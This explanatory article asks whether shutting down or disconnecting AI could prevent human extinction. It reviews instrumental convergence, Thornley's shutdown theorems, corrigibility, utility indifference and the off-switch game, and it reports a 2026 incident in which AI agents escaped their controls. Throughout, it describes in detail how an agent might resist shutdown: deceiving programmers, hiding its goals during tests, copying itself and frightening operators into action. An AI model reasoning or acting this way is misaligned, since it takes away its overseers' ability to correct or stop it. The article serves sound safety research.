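# Can Shutting Down or Disconnecting AI Systems Prevent Human Extinction?

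## The argument that a dangerous AI could be switched off

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) warn that a sufficiently advanced AI system could cause human extinction. They worry mainly about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, holds one of the bleakest views. *The Problem* (2024), by MIRI's research scientists, predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. It cites a short public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which many senior researchers in the field have endorsed.

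A common reply is that people could switch off a dangerous AI system or disconnect it from the rest of the world. US President Donald Trump made this argument when he said that people "always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." Axios quoted him in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an article about companies trying to build such switches.

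The argument treats two measures as one. Shutdown means stopping an AI system from running. Disconnection means keeping a system away from the networks, tools, machines and people through which it could act, or cutting it off from them later. Together they make up containment, which limits what a system can do without changing its goals. Containment is attractive because, if it worked, it would protect people even from a system whose goals had turned out wrong.

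### The four premises

Spelled out, the reply is an argument with four premises.

1. The system would not prevent its own shutdown, either because it would not try or because it would fail.
2. Until the shutdown, people could keep the system from acting beyond the machines on which it runs.
3. People would recognise the danger and decide to act in time, that is, before the harm became irreversible.
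4. The stop would reach every running copy of the system, at a cost smaller than the harm averted.

If all four are true, a dangerous AI will not kill everyone, because people will stop it first.

The first premise could be true because developers trained the system to accept shutdown, or because the system resists and fails. Many researchers doubt that a system would accept shutdown by default. They cite instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as staying in operation.

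Premise 2 supports the other premises, but the argument is valid without it. Even a system with full internet access would not cause extinction if it failed to prevent its shutdown, people acted in time and the shutdown reached every copy. Disconnection makes each of these conditions easier to meet. A system confined to its own machines has fewer means of resisting, does damage more slowly, which gives people longer to react, and cannot place copies of itself elsewhere. If disconnection fails, the argument depends more heavily on the other premises.

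The other three premises must all be true. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, to use an invented figure, and the chances were independent, all three would be true about 73 per cent of the time. But the chances are probably not independent. A weak system is bad at resisting, hiding and spreading, so the premises tend to be true together. A superintelligence might be good at all three, and then the premises could all be false. Success in stopping today's systems is therefore little evidence that the systems that worry MIRI could be stopped.

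Refuting the argument would not prove that extinction is coming. A system that nobody could stop might have no reason to harm anyone, or might lack the means to kill everybody.

### What there is to switch off

An AI model is more like a file than a single appliance that can be unplugged. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. After training, the weights are enough to run the model on any suitable hardware, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

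To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto specialised chips and starts a running instance, called a copy. A popular model runs as many copies at once, most of them in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with large supplies of power and cooling. Shutting down one copy stops its calculations, but the weights stay in storage, and another copy with the same abilities and tendencies can start from them a moment later.

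A model that only produced text would have to act through the people who read it. An agent can act more directly because software around the model passes its output to tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code. The software then feeds the results back to the model and repeats the cycle until the task ends. An agent can therefore write a program, install it on a rented server and leave it there. Shutting the agent down afterwards does not remove the program or undo the effects of a message that someone has already acted on.

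A kill switch is a technical and legal means, prepared in advance, of shutting a system down quickly. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot, who works on computer security and AI at the University of Toronto, defines it more narrowly, in technical terms, as the ability to interrupt an AI agent while it is acting. He says whoever deployed the agent can do this by cutting off its computing power.

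### Levels of shutdown

"Switching it off" can mean operations of very different sizes. The first three rows below are shutdowns of a running system, the fourth is a disconnection, and the last is a halt, which is a coordinated stop to the development of more capable AI.

| Level | What stops | Who could do it | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | A single running instance, or one task within it | The user or firm that deployed it | All other copies |
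| One model | Every copy that the developer hosts | The developer, or the company that rents it computers | Copies on machines outside the developer's control |
| One facility | All computing in a data centre, harmless work included | The owner, the power company or a government | The same model in other data centres |
| A network | Traffic between machines, across a company or a whole region | Network operators and governments | Any machine that still has power |
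| The whole field | Work on more capable systems | Governments, by law and treaty | Systems that already exist |

Tools for the lowest level are already on sale. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, has a product called Agent Kill Switch. Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account, and that the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs for its task. The company itself claims that the order holds against an agent that tries to evade it.

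The argument that a dangerous AI could be switched off is strongest when applied to a single facility. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, who calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial". Where a company controls the servers, cutting their power or network connection may be enough, and Vermeer believes that local measures could have dealt with the incidents seen so far. He calls doing the same on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do".

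Shutting down an AI system becomes much harder once it runs on machines that its operator does not control. Papernot gives the example of an AI that someone uses to spread a computer worm, which is malicious software that replicates itself. Defenders would have to interrupt every copy of the worm at the same time, device by device. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, makes a similar distinction, NDTV reports. He thinks an emergency shutdown is possible in theory and in practice for a centralised system under its operator's full control, but he expects far more trouble where AI programs have permission to act on other software, machines or whole systems.

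In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti asks governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence worldwide. Such a halt might keep a dangerous system from being built, but it would not stop one that was already running. These levels of intervention are easy to confuse in debate, because showing that a laboratory can stop its own copies of a model may seem to show that people can stop the model everywhere.

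### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Extinction means the death of every human. A cyberattack that blacked out a continent, or an engineered disease that killed a hundred million people, would be among the worst events in history but would leave billions alive. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that also includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. People might survive such a loss, for example under machine rule that nobody could ever overturn.

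The difference affects how fast containment has to work. To prevent a lesser catastrophe, people have to act before the first great harm, which may mean within minutes if the target is a power grid. Extinction would probably take longer, because the last people on remote islands and in submarines are harder to reach than those in large cities. Survivors could still stop the system partway, so a shutdown too late to save a city might be early enough to save the species. But if the decisive step is a single act, such as releasing a pathogen that spreads without further help, switching the AI off the next day would achieve nothing.

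Partial containment is worth more against lesser disasters than against extinction, where premise 4 has to be almost exactly true. Stopping 99 of 100 copies might cut the damage from a hacking campaign by roughly 99 per cent. If the system could rebuild, stopping the same number might only delay it, since the last copy could duplicate itself and try again. Whether it could rebuild depends on what hardware it could still reach and whether anyone was hunting for it.

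Shutting down every data centre on Earth would be justified if the alternative were certain extinction, but nobody is likely to face the choice with that certainty. Doing so on a false alarm would cause great harm because, as NDTV points out, businesses, public administrations and health services already depend on some AI systems.

### Turing and Wiener

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) discussed the off switch early on, in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May of that year. He asked where people would stand if machines came to think more intelligently than they do. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He thought that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

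Turing was discussing human pride, and he granted the possibility of a switch for the sake of argument without examining it. In another talk from about the same time he went further, and said that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. He may not have been serious, as an essayist on Oxford University Press's blog (2018) reads both passages as mockery of gloomy predictions. Quoting him does little to support either side of the present debate.

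Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, disputed the popular belief that people can always intervene in a machine's operation because they made it. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people may react too slowly. A driver who sees a wall needs time to react, and the car may hit it before then. Similarly, if a machine processes its data faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

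Wiener distinguished the power to act from the information a person needs to know when to act. A patient with locomotor ataxia, a nerve disorder, may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand because he cannot sense the position of his body. Wiener saw an operator who has a working off switch but cannot follow the machine as a similar case. The harm can also be slow. He imagined the owner of an automated bottle factory who goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

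Wiener's objection applies even to a machine that does not resist and is not cleverer than people in general. His evidence was a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The objection therefore challenges premise 3 and would still hold if premise 1 were true. Wiener also touched on premise 1 by drawing a comparison with slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Since he did not trust people to interfere in time, he concluded that they had better be quite sure of the purpose they put into the machine.

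One answer to Wiener is to let a machine operate the switch, as a circuit breaker does. OpenAI told Axios that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation removes the delay of human reflexes, but someone still has to specify in advance what a severe issue looks like, so part of the information problem remains. Neither man says much about Premise 4. Computers then filled rooms, and it was natural to picture stopping one by cutting its power.

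### The revival of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. In CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*, Trump responded that AI would not take over the world, though he conceded that "we have to be a little bit careful".

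Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke in favor of a kill switch. Rai reports in *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder* that Clark believes most major laboratories can already "pull the plug" on their systems. Clark asked whether governments should make such a switch mandatory and whether a third party could verify it. A bill on the subject was by then before the US Congress. His claim about the laboratories comes from inside the industry, and outside verification could test it.

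Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that the technologies in question form a complex, interconnected web and that the metaphor of a single switch is "reductive". Clark and Baker could both be right, since a company may well be able to stop the copies on its own servers while no one can switch off the wider web of systems. A switch limited to a company's own servers would be poorly suited to the danger Coxon described, "superhuman systems that can hack anything".

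## Whether an AI would have reason to resist shutdown

A system that can hack anything can presumably hack its own off switch. Whether it would try depends on its goals, and premise 1 would be much more likely to hold if no system ever tried. People usually expect resistance because of instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a system to fear death or be hostile to people. When writers on the subject say that a system "wants" or "prefers" to keep running, they need only mean that it acts as if it ranked outcomes and chose accordingly.

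### From a useful means to a likely motive

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies such as self-protection that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play when it is off, so by its own standard any action that allows a shutdown has very low value. He expected such a robot to fight attempts to unplug it, break into other machines, and copy itself.

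Roboticists often reassure nervous onlookers that "We can always unplug it!" *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that a robot able to predict the consequences of events can predict being unplugged, and will adopt the subgoal of preventing it. Omohundro later condensed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), where he reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it, although some adults in his audiences had objected angrily.

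The argument assumes a robot that pursues its goal consistently, and Omohundro gave a reason to expect one. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off by its own standards, and other agents can take its money. He thought that a system able to improve itself would remove such inconsistencies and end up acting as if it maximised expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

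In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the general thesis of instrumental convergence and gave a more guarded argument for self-preservation. An agent whose goal concerns the future can often advance that goal later if it still exists, so it has a reason to continue existing even if its designers gave its survival no value in itself. Bostrom claimed only that such agents would care about survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions. The AI researcher Stuart Russell made the same point about a robot sent for a drink: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Thornley 2024, *The shutdown problem*).

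A language model could find a reason to resist shutdown through ordinary planning. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes how an agent built on such a model may reason that continuing to run is the best way to make sure it finishes its task.

The reason to survive disappears when the agent's presence would not help achieve its goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee loses nothing by stopping if it expects a better robot to take over. Bostrom also notes that software can copy itself exactly, so it need not place much value on any particular machine or copy. Such a system would have more reason to protect its goals, because a successor with different goals would not work towards the present ones. By this reasoning, a system might accept the shutdown of a single copy but resist retraining or the withdrawal of the whole model.

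The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reconstructs the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows.

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent would have a better chance of achieving its goal if it preserved itself.
2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. Avoiding shutdown is a form of self-preservation, so these agents are likely to avoid shutdown.

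Thorstad objects to inferring what an agent will do from what would help it. A companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An artificial agent may have several goals too. If one of them is respect for human wishes, defying a shutdown order would advance some of its goals but set back that one. Predicting what it will do requires knowing its goals and how much weight it gives each.

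The people who do rob banks are presumably those whose competing values are weak or absent. Despite the objection, the argument still holds for agents with narrow goals. The dispute is then about how likely developers are to build such agents, perhaps without meaning to.

Thorstad also finds the conclusion too weak to show that the off switch would fail when people most need it. A robot that resists shutdown to finish a game of chess causes only minor trouble. The argument has to cover situations in which the agent's continued operation would cause an existential catastrophe, and such a catastrophe would make many goals harder to achieve. The coffee robot, for example, could not serve anyone if everyone were dead. Defenders of the argument therefore have to add that the agent places no value on human welfare, or that its other goals can outweigh the catastrophe. Bostrom's examples of possible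 goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible, and human extinction need not interfere with either.

### An agent that can influence its own shutdown button

Thornley, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, made the argument precise. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The problem arises only for agents that can influence whether they are shut down. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has no information that people could turn it off and no way to stop them, so its preferences do not affect whether it is shut down.

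In Thornley's model, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Each option changes only the probability of a press.

Suppose an AI agent values running at 10 and being off at 0. If it leaves its off button alone, it expects an 80% chance of shutdown, so it has a 20% chance of getting 10, for an expected value of 2. If it interferes with the button, the chance of shutdown falls to 10% and the expected value rises to 9. An agent that maximizes expected value would therefore interfere.

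Thornley proves this for a broad class of agents, those that meet six conditions. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The proof is useful largely for its list of conditions, because an agent that has a preference but leaves the button alone must violate at least one of them.

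| Condition | In plain terms | Thornley's view of an agent without it |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | The agent's ranking of two prospects does not depend on what else is available | Shows some promise, but a proposed design has known failures |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its own next choice before it acts | An agent that cannot look one step ahead is hardly useful |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | The agent does not mind tampering in itself | The natural candidate, but developers could not be confident that training had worked |
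| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between prospects that the agent likes equally changes nothing | May be feasible, with no clear benefit |
| Transitivity | An agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C | May be feasible, with no clear benefit |
| Better chances | An agent that prefers A to B also prefers a higher probability of A | Sensible action under uncertainty seems to require this condition |

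The result would not apply to an agent that did not care whether it was on or off, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely be so indifferent. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover anywhere from none to five in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must therefore prefer a short run with four facts to the same long run. It can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. The proof assumes that the agent can always rank two prospects or treat them as exactly equal. POST-agency, a design that builds on Thornley's work, drops this assumption.

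An agent may interfere with shutdown even though doing so usually uses time, energy or computing power. In the invented example, the agent would accept any loss up to 7, the difference between 9 and 2. Thornley's third theorem links the loss an agent will accept to its patience. Under his assumptions, an agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown and find the 101. More patient agents will give up more. Developers could build impatient agents, but these would be less useful, since most worthwhile work involves waiting for results.

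Thornley doubts that developers who train an agent to dislike tampering with shutdown could be confident the training had worked. If they penalised the agent for blocking a person's way to the button, it might learn an aversion only to that act. It could still build a decoy button, mislead people about what it was doing, threaten them, or create a version of itself that does not respond to the button. The aversion might also be too weak, and could hold throughout training but give way when the agent met an opportunity far more valuable than any it had seen before.

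### A shutdown request as evidence of danger

In Thornley's model, nobody asks the agent to shut down before it chooses what to do. Thorstad thinks this omission matters because an order can change what an agent prefers. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting he finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to.

Thorstad therefore adds a stage at which a person may request a shutdown. A sensible agent should respond to the request by raising its estimate of the chance that carrying on will end badly, because people rarely interrupt a useful machine for no reason. The off-switch game, a formal model of a robot uncertain about human preferences, uses the same idea.

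In the invented example, suppose that after the request the agent assigns probability *p* to a catastrophe if it keeps running, and values the catastrophe at −100. Running is now worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*, which is less than 0, the value of being off, once *p* exceeds 1/11 (about 9 per cent). At 20 per cent, running is worth −12, interfering −10.8 and leaving the button alone −2.4, so the agent will not interfere. It may even press the button itself. Thornley would count that as a failure, but Thorstad drops the requirement that agents not do this, because he does not assume it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

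If the agent does not care about the catastrophe, running is still worth 10 to it whatever *p* is. Leaving the button alone is still worth 2 and interfering is still worth 9, so the request does not weaken the agent's reason to interfere and could even strengthen it. If the request leads the agent to expect a press with a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.8, leaving the button alone is worth only 0.5, and the agent gains more by interfering than before.

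Even an agent that does care will allow a shutdown only if it thinks danger is likely enough. Suppose it thinks that 1 per cent of the situations it works in are dangerous, and that its operators request a shutdown in 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. After a request, it puts the chance of danger at 1 in 12, just below the threshold for allowing the shutdown, so it interferes. If the operators raised false alarms half as often, its estimate would be about 15 per cent and it would allow the shutdown. A system that knew much more than its operators might have good grounds for discounting their fears, but it might also be wrong. Thorstad answers that people can make the request more emphatic and give their reasons, which should carry more weight than a bare order.

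A shutdown request also has to give the agent new information. An agent about to cause a disaster by accident can learn from an operator's alarm that something is wrong, but an agent that has chosen a plan knowing it will kill people learns only that somebody has noticed. Thorstad's point is therefore more reassuring about accidents than about deliberate harm.

Thorstad also argues, without relying on evidence, that Thornley's theorem does not apply to an agent that respects human wishes. Such an agent is not indifferent to tampering with a button, because it sees a difference between doing so and doing so after someone has asked it to stop. Thornley has doubts about training in an aversion to tampering, but Thorstad replies that developers would need this training only if the agent were already disposed to cause a catastrophe and defy orders. His dog sometimes disobeys him, he writes, "but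 he will not eat me". The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, since people have selected dogs for their temperament for thousands of years and can usually overpower a bad one.

### Which goals training leaves open

Both sides now need to know what goals a trained system would have. Early mathematical work considered the range of possible goals instead of predicting which ones a system would have. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled shutdown as a state that an agent can never leave. They proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to the states of a simple world, an agent does at least as well by keeping more states within reach, which usually means staying on. But training rules out many possible goals, so a result that holds for most of them may not hold for a trained system.

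*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Krakovna and Kramar of DeepMind, considers only the goals that training leaves open. This "training-compatible goal set" contains every assignment of rewards under which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. The paper's example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end fit that training equally well. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

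In the proof, a trained agent faces a new situation where it can shut down or move on to other states, none of which it met in training. Because training gave it no rewards there, rearranging the rewards among these states produces another goal that fits the training just as well. The next step is to start with a goal that favours shutdown and swap the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. Suppose shutdown earns 50 once, and sitting in a certain room earns 1 per step, with later steps discounted so that an endless stay is worth 10 in total. The agent shuts down, because 50 is more than 10. After the swap, shutdown earns 1 and the room earns 50 per step, or 500 in total, so the agent stays on.

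Every goal that favours shutdown thus has at least one counterpart that favours staying on, and with *n* rooms of this kind it has *n*. If training is equally likely to produce each compatible goal, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 50 per cent for one room and 90 per cent for nine.

Krakovna and Kramar list what this figure assumes and invite others to test how likely the assumptions are to hold. They assume that the agent acquires a goal, that it does so at random from the compatible set, and that it discounts the future only slightly. They also assume that no state it can reach from the new situation occurred in training, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that no reward is negative. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the result as analytic rather than experimental. It also repeats Turner's own argument that trained systems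 do not optimise reward, so theorems about optimal behaviour may not apply to them.

Thorstad criticises the random draw. He imagines coming across someone's unattended pet albino snake, a situation he has never faced. He could steal the snake, kill it or frighten children with it, but having many bad options hardly lowers the chance that he will walk away, because experience has taught him what theft is and that it is wrong. Under the random draw, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have learned nothing about stealing albino ones. He argues that present-day models do much better than that because they learn general features of situations and respond to those features in new cases. A model that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar settings may well honour them in an unfamiliar one.

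This is a serious objection to the figure of *n*/(*n* + 1), which should not be read as a forecast about any real system, but it does less to remove the underlying worry. The CoinRun agent did generalise, but the simple rule it learned and applied to new levels was not the one its trainers intended. Training can constrain how a system behaves in new situations without making it behave as people want.

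Thorstad raises a different problem for Turner's count. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can wander about counting sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same mathematics implies that entering it is the better choice for most goals. Either telling dangerous agents about Dreamland is an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would treat counting sheep there as no better than being off. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but it means that the number of states an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it will do. Krakovna and Kramar's proof also relies on shutdown being a single state that the agent visits once, so it would not hold after the same change.

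Turner and colleagues also conjectured that agents would go beyond avoiding shutdown and accumulate resources at the expense of others. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine instrumental convergence, assuming that an agent's desires are random. According to Thorstad, Gallow found that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but that disempowering humanity could close options off, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Resisting shutdown is therefore distinct from seeking control over people, though a system that did seek control would have an obvious reason to resist.

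### Whether a system would care about people

Thorstad's objections are strongest if an AI system gives real weight to human wishes or welfare. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives one reason to doubt that it would. The thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Bostrom draws on the view, associated with David Hume, that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act. On this view, a superintelligence could understand that people want it to stop and still have no desire to comply.

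Bostrom makes clear that the thesis concerns what is possible, so it does not show that indifferent systems are likely. He also wrote that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with human-like values, but that was in 2012, before developers trained models on vast amounts of human writing.

Failures in training give more direct grounds for concern, and Thorstad describes several. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. In another case, researchers wanted a system to place a red Lego brick on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top when it released the brick. The system stood the red brick on end and let it fall. Sometimes the reward is correct and the agent still learns the wrong goal. One agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and where keys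 were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, and that no known failure of this kind shows nearly as much indifference as a catastrophe would require. He argues that language models understand moral reasons and are much less likely to take a careless instruction literally. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o answered that it would not, and gave sensible reasons.

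The test shows that the model can recognise the acceptable answer, which in Bostrom's terms is evidence about its beliefs. The dispute is about its motives, and the test provides little evidence of what an agent would do with the power to act. A system could give the same answer whether it cared about people or had only learned what they like to hear.

Thorstad's reassurance could fail even if a system cared somewhat about people. One danger he considers is that an agent might value some other goal so highly that it outweighs any harm to humanity. In the invented example, if running is worth 1,000 instead of 10 and the catastrophe stays at −100, the agent accepts shutdown only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 10/11, about 91 per cent, even though it dislikes the catastrophe as much as before. Thorstad regards values this lopsided as a strong assumption that needs its own defence,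 which the formal results do not supply.

Observing a system might show what it values, but, as Thorstad grants, a system with harmful goals would have reason to hide them. Suppose that interfering with the shutdown button during a test would lower the chance of shutdown only from 0.8 to 0.79 and would prompt the developers to retrain the system. An agent that planned to resist later would do better to leave the button alone, and its behaviour would look the same to the developers as that of a system with no objection to shutdown.

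## Designs for an AI that accepts shutdown

If developers cannot tell from tests whether a system would resist shutdown, they could try to build one that has no reason to resist. Such a design would make premise 1 true through the system's goals, because the system would leave its off switch alone even if it could outwit the people guarding the switch.

### Corrigibility and the indifferent agent

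Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. They set four conditions.

1. The system tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
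4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself. Any new agents it builds must be corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues doubted, as Thornley later did, that penalizing an agent for lying or blocking the shutdown button would be enough, since the agent would look for ways around the penalties. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an agent with no incentive to lie or block the button.

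In one model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent has one utility function if nobody presses the button and another, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. The size of that reward is hard to set. A proof shows that if it is too low, the agent will give up something it values to prevent a press, and if it is too high, the agent will do the same to bring one about.

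Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the agent expects a 50 per cent chance of a press. By giving up work worth 1, it can lower that chance to 10 per cent by falsely reassuring its programmers, or raise it to 90 per cent by frightening them. The lost work counts only if nobody presses the button. These invented figures give the following expected utilities.

| Reward for shutting down after a press | Leave the button alone | Reassure the programmers | Frighten the programmers |
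|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent loses 10 by stopping. If its reward for shutting down is only 2, it deceives its programmers to keep them from pressing the button. If the reward is 20, it frightens them into pressing it. Soares and colleagues consider the second outcome potentially very dangerous, since an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to get somebody to press it. If the reward is exactly 10, the agent leaves the button alone. This method of matching the reward to the loss is called utility indifference and comes from Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors.

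An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working. If the button broke in the example above and repairing it took work worth 1, the agent would expect 10 from leaving the button broken and 9.5 from repairing it. It would therefore not repair the button, failing condition 3. It would also build a helper without a shutdown button if that saved any effort, failing condition 4. Arbital's *Utility indifference* says the AI should be indifferent to a press and also want the switch to go on existing and working, even if the AI could rewrite itself. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements. They also assume in their model that somebody has already defined safe shutdown, and they call defining it a difficult problem in its own right.

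Developers cannot easily apply this method to a language model, which has no explicit utility function to which they could add the reward. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) find that many designs are hard to build with machine learning or hard to test on today's agents. They name three exceptions with experimental support, which do not include the indifferent agent of 2015. The first is safe interruptibility, a relative of indifference that uses learning methods that lead the agent to behave as if nobody had ever interrupted it. The second is Hudson's 2025 proposal to train agents to act as if they could refuse shutdown requests without penalty, but to accept the requests when they come. The third is POST-agency, which researchers have tried on language models.

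### The off-switch game

An indifferent agent learns nothing about the quality of its work when someone presses the button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that treats the press as evidence. The robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait so she can switch it off.

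Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options have these expected values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best to wait for the human's decision because she will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is strictly better than acting or switching off whenever the robot thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad and the human always chooses correctly. Waiting helps for the same reason that information helps with any decision when getting it has no downside.

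Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. This is more than 2, the value of acting at once, only if *e* is below 0.4.

The figure of 0.4 is also the robot's own estimate of the chance that its plan is bad. This follows from the payoffs. If the robot thinks the plan is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half, and the person overseeing it errs with probability *e*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. With these payoffs, the robot defers only to someone who errs less often than it expects to err itself.

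A robot that is certain its plan is good expects 10 from acting and 10 from waiting for a faultless human, so it gains nothing by deferring. If the human might make a mistake, the robot expects to lose by deferring. A robot that is 99 per cent sure will bypass a human who errs more than 1 per cent of the time. This is a problem for premise 1, because a superintelligence might be that sure about many questions and wrong about some of them.

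People may err less often when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who behaves this way. For one setting of their formula, she would wrongly allow about 45 per cent of plans that leave her 1 unit worse off, but only about 12 per cent of plans that leave her 10 units worse off. Deferring to her is therefore safest when the stakes are highest, provided she can see what they are. The paper's example of someone who cannot is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

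Designers could make the robot defer more readily by making it doubt itself more than the evidence warrants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot then produces less value, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which a robot that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to wait but is too inefficient to be useful.

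### When the robot has no reason to listen

The game assumes that the robot is uncertain about what people actually value. Soares and colleagues had already imagined designers who tell a system to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and expect to correct it by voicing their dissatisfaction. The system would study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. It would be unsure what satisfies people but certain that satisfaction is the goal, so the designers' protests could not correct this mistake. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL framework* (2018), Ryan Carey similarly argued that programmers' mistakes in describing what people might value can remove the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command.

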